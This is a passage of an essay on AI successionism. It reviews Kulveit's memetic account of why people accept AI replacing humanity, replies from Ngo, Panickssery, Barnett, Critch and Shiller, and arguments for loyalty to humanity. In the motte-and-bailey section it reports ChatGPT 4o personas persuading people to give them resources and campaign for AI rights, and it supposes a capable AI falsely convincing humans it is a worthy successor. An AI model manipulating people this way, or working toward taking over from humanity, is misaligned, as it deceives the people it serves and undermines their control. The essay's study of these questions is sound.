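Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that memeplexes are powerful and deserve more study, but he thought Kulveit's post was probably a small step backwards. He considers it bad form to explain your opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts, first a neutral account of how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of why successionism spreads. He also thought someone could write a very similar post about AI safety, and he described Kulveit's as a new weapon for the safety side.

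Others suggested what such a post might say. One commenter cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they have a secret, high-stakes insight. The LessWrong moderator who recommended Kulveit's post wondered whether believing that doom is very likely might be the comfortable position, since someone who already expects the worst is barely hurt by further bad news and need not feel that everything depends on their own efforts.

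Kulveit accepted part of this. He has similar concerns about what he calls the doom memeplex, but he thought other writers had covered it better than they had covered successionism. He agreed that he should have used several examples, but defended including a case study because readers find the abstract theory pointless without one. He added that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. If so, such explanations should be treated with caution, because they weaken true and false beliefs alike and so do not help anyone choose between them.

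### Reasoned belief and simpler explanations

Another commenter doubted that dissonance explains most successionists, and suggested that they may have thought hard about value, consciousness and the long-term future. Shapiro partly fits this description, because he still finds the arguments for successionism compelling even though he has abandoned the belief and no longer needs it for comfort. A different commenter, who does not work in AI, reasoned that humans may well destroy themselves with some other technology, and that powerful AI would at least leave something intelligent in the solar system.

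Kulveit finds the spread of successionism puzzling because it lacks the usual advantages of helping people predict what they will see, change the physical world or coordinate with one another. Its ingredients also seem too weak to explain its spread, since misanthropy is unattractive and many ideologies claim to understand history. He does not believe that good arguments explain it either. He thinks ethics and forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that they often choose reasons to suit what they already believe. He says that "close to zero philosophers" endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, and that those who look at the arguments see clear mistakes. He grants that some people arrive at successionism through rigorous reasoning, but guesses that they are few.

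Kulveit's claim about philosophers is based on his impression rather than a count, and a few philosophers do defend replacement. The claim is also about the popular versions of successionism he quotes. Philosophers might well reject a slogan from Twitter but take seriously a more careful argument for the same conclusion.

Another objection is that many successionists never feel the distress that successionism is supposed to relieve. They assume that progress is good, so they never seriously consider what could go wrong. In Kulveit's account, faith in progress clashes with fear of AI, but in these people it may prevent the fear from arising. His account may therefore explain only the successionists who have worried about AI.

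The moderator also asked how much would be lost by dropping memetics and talking only about motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what one wants to be true. For a single engineer, the answer is very little. Memetics adds an explanation of where she found such a convenient story and why others tell similar ones, but there are other explanations for this. Torres sees the wish for posthumans to replace us as part of the "dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview", which has its own intellectual history. A newcomer could absorb it from colleagues without any inner conflict. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* offers an economic explanation in which humanism arose when ordinary people became valuable as workers and soldiers, and automation is now reversing the incentives that made it popular.

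### Why the origin of a belief does not settle its truth

Successionism could spread entirely because it is comforting and still be correct. A mother may believe her son is innocent of a crime because she could not bear the alternative, and he may still be innocent. Kulveit makes his own case against successionism in an appendix.

If AI engineers would have come to see AI replacing humanity as good whether or not it was, the fact that many of them believe it is no reason for anyone else to agree. Any arguments they offer would still need an answer. Kulveit gives a plausible motive for the belief, which is that it is comforting, but he offers no evidence about how the writers he quotes reached their views, so he hasn't shown that comfort rather than argument persuaded any of them.

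### What the account predicts

Kulveit predicts that the dissonance will grow stronger as AGI gets nearer, and that it will be stronger in people who are socially closer to those developing it. Other things being equal, successionism should then be more common inside AI companies than outside them, and should spread as AGI approaches.

Nobody seems to have tested this. AI company staff attended Faggella's symposium, and Musk's "bootloader" post was warmer in tone than his 2014 warning. Both fit the prediction. But people who already like the idea of AI successors may be more likely to take jobs in AI, and they may then persuade their colleagues. A better test would follow the same employees for several years and ask about their distress as well as their beliefs. If Kulveit is right, the most distressed employees should be the most likely to adopt a comforting story, and should feel better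 afterwards.

Even then, he does not predict which story they would adopt. If successionism stayed rare, he could reply that they had relieved the tension by believing that the risk is low instead.

Teslo's November 2026 account of San Francisco describes a case that fits only part of Kulveit's theory. The AI developer who told her that AI would rule humanity permanently was about as close to AGI as anyone could be, and some people around her thought AI was only months away from improving itself without human help. Yet he did not present himself as a hero or the future as good. He said that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point", and Teslo writes that he said it as casually as someone stating a fact about the tides. To her he sounded resigned, as if somebody else had already settled the matter.

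The developer may have accepted AI rule simply because he thought it was inevitable. If nobody can prevent an outcome, a person who works towards it need not feel guilty. One of Kulveit's readers expected this reaction to be the most common. People deal with death by accepting it as inevitable, avoiding the subject or deciding that it gives life meaning, and the reader thought Kulveit had written mostly about the last of these. But the developer expected humans to survive under AI rule, so his resignation is only indirect evidence about successionism. During three weeks in the city, Teslo had overheard people say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she did not think this view was common.

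People who believe superintelligence is inevitable can also see themselves as heroes. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. A chief executive can imagine being in that role more easily than one of several thousand employees can.

### Kulveit's defences

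Kulveit hopes that knowing about the process will act as a "weak antibody". He advises people to pause when they find a surprisingly elegant way out of the tension, especially one that makes them feel enlightened or heroic. He also suggests dealing with the discomfort directly by spending time in nature, sitting with the feeling and asking whether some of it comes from an underlying anxiety. He wants people to develop better pro-human ideologies, but warns against any that depend on AI being incapable, because they will collapse as AI improves.

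Kulveit's advice to pause takes little effort to follow and applies equally to people who feel heroic for opposing AI. But he gives no evidence that it works, and it probably would not have helped the man Teslo met, whose story did not flatter him. The reader who compared AI with death suggested a better rule for that man, which is to distrust any account in which human action makes no difference. The man could start by asking what it would take to stop superintelligence, and whether anyone has tried.

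## What are the arguments for loyalty to humanity, and do they hold?

Critics of successionism make two kinds of argument for loyalty to humanity. Some depend on partiality toward humans, so they persuade only people who already give humans extra weight. Others appeal to uncertainty, consent or the claim that humanity doesn't need to be sacrificed, and someone who judged the future impartially could accept them. Proof that AIs live better lives than we do might undermine these impartial arguments but not the partial ones. Successionists nonetheless have more reason to consider the impartial arguments.

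### Critch on unnecessary sacrifice

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gives brief moral replies to four of the six attitudes he lists. He tells misanthropes that destroying humanity is far too great a punishment for the harm people have done or may yet do. He thinks sacrificing humanity for a transhumanist future would be "unnecessarily disloyal to humanity". He tells people who see AIs as our children that developing AI does not require giving up humanity, and he considers dying out for the sake of artificial lovers "almost surely unnecessary". He gives no moral reply to egoists and the shortsighted, who would probably not care about one.

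The charge of disloyalty depends on the premises that people owe humanity some loyalty and that they could have AI without giving up humanity. Critch doesn't defend the first premise. An impartial judge could accept the second without the first, since humans and AIs together are worth more than AIs alone.

The second premise fails if humans and AIs need the same land and energy, though how badly depends on the scale of the competition. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI civilisation that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to us. Someone who wanted to maximise total value no matter what would still want that last fraction, but anyone with even slight loyalty to humanity would let us keep it. The conflict would be much more severe while both depended on Earth, which is when Critch expects the danger to come.

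### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't argue for this preference on impartial grounds, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans.

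Her preference allows a great deal of change. She imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She contrasts this with the evolution of chimps into humans, in which each generation grew out of the one before, with no single moment of replacement. The llamas are good and peaceful, so her objection is mainly to the break in descent. She might even accept descendants who had evolved at enormous speed inside a perfect computer simulation, provided every generation had lived a full life. She values her children for themselves, whether or not they produce grandchildren.

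Panickssery calls this preference hardwired. One reader of her essay answered that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents, and that resisting it takes hard work. Another thought the comparison unfair, because that urge undermines our other goals and a preference for humans doesn't have to. The first reader replied that the preference might do so too. Someone who wants as much joy as possible, in every kind of mind, may have to choose between that goal and a world reserved for humans.

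The objection succeeds against the appeal to biology. A preference's origin is no reason to keep it, just as Kulveit's account of successionism's origins does not refute it. Panickssery's better defence is that she has thought about her preference and still holds it. That gives nobody else a reason to share it, and she admits that it would be odd to expect strangers to prefer her family to their own. But she expects most people to want their own descendants to exist. If she is right, they have a common interest in preventing humanity's replacement, and they can act on it without agreeing on a theory of value.

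### Is favouring humanity like favouring a race?

*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, reaches a similar position from the debate over AI art. AI companies defend image generators by saying they learn from pictures as human artists do, and artists reply that the machines only copy. The essayist points out that both sides assume a machine that really learned like a human would deserve to be treated like one. The essayist rejects this assumption, arguing that an AI may resemble us in some respects but isn't human, and that a humanist can put humans first without further justification.

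The essayist applies the same reasoning to succession, writing that if it is selfish to refuse to make way for a more intelligent AI, then "let us be selfish". The essayist argues that we value knowledge because it improves our lives or because it is fun, so a book of wonderful theorems floating in an empty universe would be worthless.

A racist could also say that his own group comes first and that he needs no further reason. The essayist replies that racism is wrong because it diminishes the dignity of other humans. This assumes that humanity is the right group to put first, which a successionist disputes. The essayist also concedes caring about certain "people-y qualities" that some animals have and friendly aliens might have. An AI with those qualities would presumably deserve care too, which weakens the essay's case.

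A better answer is that whether partiality is wrong depends on what people use it to justify. Suppose a government planned to sterilise the inhabitants of an island and settle it with others who were certain to be happier. The islanders could refuse without claiming to be superior to anyone, and it would be absurd to call them racist for refusing. Humans can refuse to make way for AI on the same grounds. But if humans made conscious AIs suffer for human convenience, "they aren't human" would be as poor an excuse as race.

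### Valuable to whom?

Samuel argues against the idea that AIs could be more valuable than us. She writes in Vox that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". If nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, a successionist can't use that vantage point to rank AIs above humans.

But a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it. Samuel's premise therefore doesn't determine whether humans' or AIs' interests should come first. An impartial judge could compare the two without a cosmic vantage point by adding up how much each life matters to the being that lives it, and the total might still be higher for the AIs.

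Her argument is stronger before the AIs exist, because humans value their own survival and there are no AIs yet who could lose anything. A successionist would have to say that failing to create a happy being is itself a loss, which some utilitarians believe and many other people find strange.

### Loyalty to the species or to living people

Matthew Barnett, whom Kulveit quotes on inevitability, accepts partiality and feels loyal to his family, his friends and other people now alive. But he does not see why anyone should feel loyal to the human species as a category that includes people who may never be born. He compares this to a nationalist who cares more about the nation's survival than about its citizens. He adds that every generation dies and hands the world to others anyway, and he does not find it obvious that AI successors would be much worse than human ones.

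He concludes that loyalty may be a reason to speed AI up, since AI could lead to medicine that saves people who are alive today. He supposes that AI carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 680 million in total. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would reduce everyone's risk by one percentage point but cause the deaths of about 8.3% of the people now alive.

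Barnett's calculation depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 85%, as Critch estimates, a pause that cut it by a tenth would reduce it by 8.5 percentage points. That benefit would slightly outweigh the harm of delay, even if future generations counted for nothing. Barnett also overstates that harm by assuming that AI would immediately begin preventing every death.

Barnett does not want AI to replace anyone by force. He calls human extinction a devastating tragedy and disputes only the claim that it would destroy all future value, because an AI civilisation could carry on. His argument is therefore an objection to delaying AI for humanity's sake, and it does not support letting living people die to make room for AI.

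Barnett describes two futures to show that people care more about the living than about the species. In one, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies peacefully, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the futures differ in the welfare of the living as well as in who comes next. A fairer test would give everyone the same hundred years in both futures and vary only who inherits the Earth, their great-grandchildren or aliens. Many living people care about that, so loyalty to them has to take some account of their descendants.

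### Deciding before we understand

Kulveit's appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives several arguments that do not require special attachment to humans. One is that we understand consciousness, meaning and value poorly, and replacing humanity may be irreversible. If the successors turned out to have no inner life, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an AI future is worth 2 if the AIs are conscious and 0 if they are not. If we are 90% sure that they are conscious, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. If we waited until we knew, we could choose the AI future if the AIs were conscious and keep the human one otherwise, for an expected value of 1.8 + 0.1 × 1, or 1.9. Even an impartial judge who was fairly confident that the AIs were conscious should therefore wait, unless waiting would destroy more than about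 5% of the future's value.

Someone who thinks conscious AIs would be worth a thousand times as much as humans should tolerate a loss of only about 0.01%. A delay of a thousand years would still be a smaller loss than that if the future lasted a billion years. The more serious danger is that humanity might destroy itself during the wait and leave no intelligence behind.

A commenter on Kulveit's post argues that the main case for AI is that we may well destroy ourselves with some other technology. The commenter thinks a powerful AI would be better at surviving and might be kind enough to preserve us too. That is a reason to want AI alongside humanity as insurance, but not a reason for humans to go. An AI without consciousness would also preserve intelligence but no one who could benefit from it. The argument further assumes that powerful AI would not ruin us itself.

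### Does allowing a later handover concede too much?

Kulveit would leave the decision about any handover to a much wiser humanity. A commenter who favours a union of humans and AI would also like us to grow wiser first, but thinks this is unrealistic because AI is improving far faster than human biology and the world still has plenty of wars eight decades after the founding of the United Nations. Those are good reasons to doubt that we will have time. But if wiser people would make a better decision, slow human progress is also a reason to slow AI down.

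Another commenter thinks Kulveit concedes too much. Successionists can reply that they too expect AI to take over one day and merely want to prepare for it. The commenter also argues that most people do not object to succession merely because humans can still improve. If human intelligence reached its limit tomorrow, they would still not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered.

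The concession does little to weaken Kulveit's argument, which is about who should decide and when. A future humanity might want almost anything, so the possibility that it might want a handover is no reason to arrange one now. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* makes the same concession for future humans who trust an AI enough to leave their future to it. The concession matters far more to someone like Panickssery, who wants the human line to continue, because she would lose what she cares about even if wiser people decided to end it.

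Kulveit also accuses successionists of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which they claim that the forms of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good, but when challenged defend only the modest claim that some form might one day be good. A careful successionist could make only the modest claim and try to build a worthy successor, but Kulveit's warning about persuasion would still apply. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an older chatbot, persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though few people would want that chatbot to run the future. A more capable AI could convince us that it was a worthy successor even if it wasn't.

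### Consent

Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to decide this for everyone who might come later, and that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here.

The first of these claims is the strongest. Kulveit cites no survey, but most people probably don't want AI to replace their children. A strict utilitarian would care about their refusal only because of its effects, but many impartial people think it is wrong to override someone's refusal even when the results would be good. The appeals to the dead and the unborn are weaker, since we can't consult either group and our ancestors disagreed widely with one another.

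The argument from consent could also work against the people who now rely on it. A commenter on Panickssery's essay suggested that most humans might, after reflection, favour some kind of succession and regard having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse. Parents who wanted unenhanced children would then be a minority, and the argument would protect them only if it rested on each person's right to refuse rather than the majority's right to decide.

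The commenter who favours union rejects the choice between force and trickery, because AI could take the lead while humanity survived. A union in which both flourished would not be succession, and few of Kulveit's arguments would count against it. The disagreement is about whether such a union would last. The commenter expects humans to be permanently less capable than AI, so their survival would depend on AIs continuing to want them around.

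### The philosophers who defend replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues directly for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He claims that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do it with comparatively little sacrifice. He also thinks we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, including a capacity for better lives than ours. If we can, he concludes, we should engineer our own extinction so that these beings can have the planet's resources.

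This supplies the premise about resources that many popular versions leave out, but it also opens the argument to objections. Extinction is a small loss only if it happens gently, for instance because people stop having children, and even then it is a large loss for those who want grandchildren. The argument also works only if we count beings who don't yet exist as a future generation to whom we owe the planet. And if those beings could live elsewhere, they would not need us to leave.

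Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a much milder view. They believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to kill everyone, they would build humanoid robots to carry on some of what was valuable about us. Each robot might learn a particular person's memories, manner and tastes, while its makers filtered out antisocial tendencies. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they explain that they would train an AI to behave and think like a human rather than upload anyone's mind.

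They accept that such robots would probably not be conscious as we are, but argue that part of our value would survive. The robots could behave morally towards one another, even without moral motives. They might also restart life from chemicals, or guide the evolution of simple organisms towards beings like us.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that this plan accepts extinction too quickly and takes effort away from preventing it. A rogue AI would probably interfere with the robots, and if friendly AIs were strong enough to stop it, they could presumably save the humans too. Erler grants that it may be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. His deeper objection concerns consciousness. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote a great novel in that state, and fewer still if nobody would ever consciously read it. He thinks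 the proposal would be far stronger if the successors were conscious, and stronger still if the people who had made up humanity lived on in them, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction.

Loyalists could accept most of the plan. Panickssery herself thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable. She objects to choosing replacement when humanity could survive. Shiller recommends that choice, but Lavazza and Vilaça do not.

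### Happier successors and humans who refuse

Suppose we could create AIs that were certain to be conscious and happier than us, but they would need the whole Earth and humans refused to make way.

Several of the impartial arguments would lose most of their force. We could no longer object that the successors might have no inner life, that they had only convinced us they were happy, or that a likely succession would be worse than an ideal one. Critch could not call the sacrifice unnecessary, because there would be no room for both humans and successors. Kulveit could still say that happiness may not be all that matters and that wiser people should decide, but he would have less uncertainty to point to.

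The argument from consent would remain, since only force or trickery could remove people who had refused. Barnett would also object to the use of force. The arguments from partiality would be unaffected, because Panickssery and the LessWrong essayist never claimed that humans were happier than AIs could be.

How far partiality toward humanity can go depends on its form. Someone who gave human welfare three times as much weight would choose ten billion humans with a welfare of 1 each over ten billion AIs with a welfare of 2 each, by 30 billion to 20 billion. But if a hundred billion of these AIs could live in our place, their total would be 200 billion, and the same person would have to favor the AIs. A large enough AI population can outweigh any fixed amount of extra weight, but not a right to refuse, such as a couple's right to stay in their home when a larger and happier family would like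 to have it.

That right is clearest while the AIs are only a plan, because refusing then deprives nobody of a life. If they already existed and would die without our land, they would have lives to lose too. We could still defend ourselves, but we would have to explain why we could not share.
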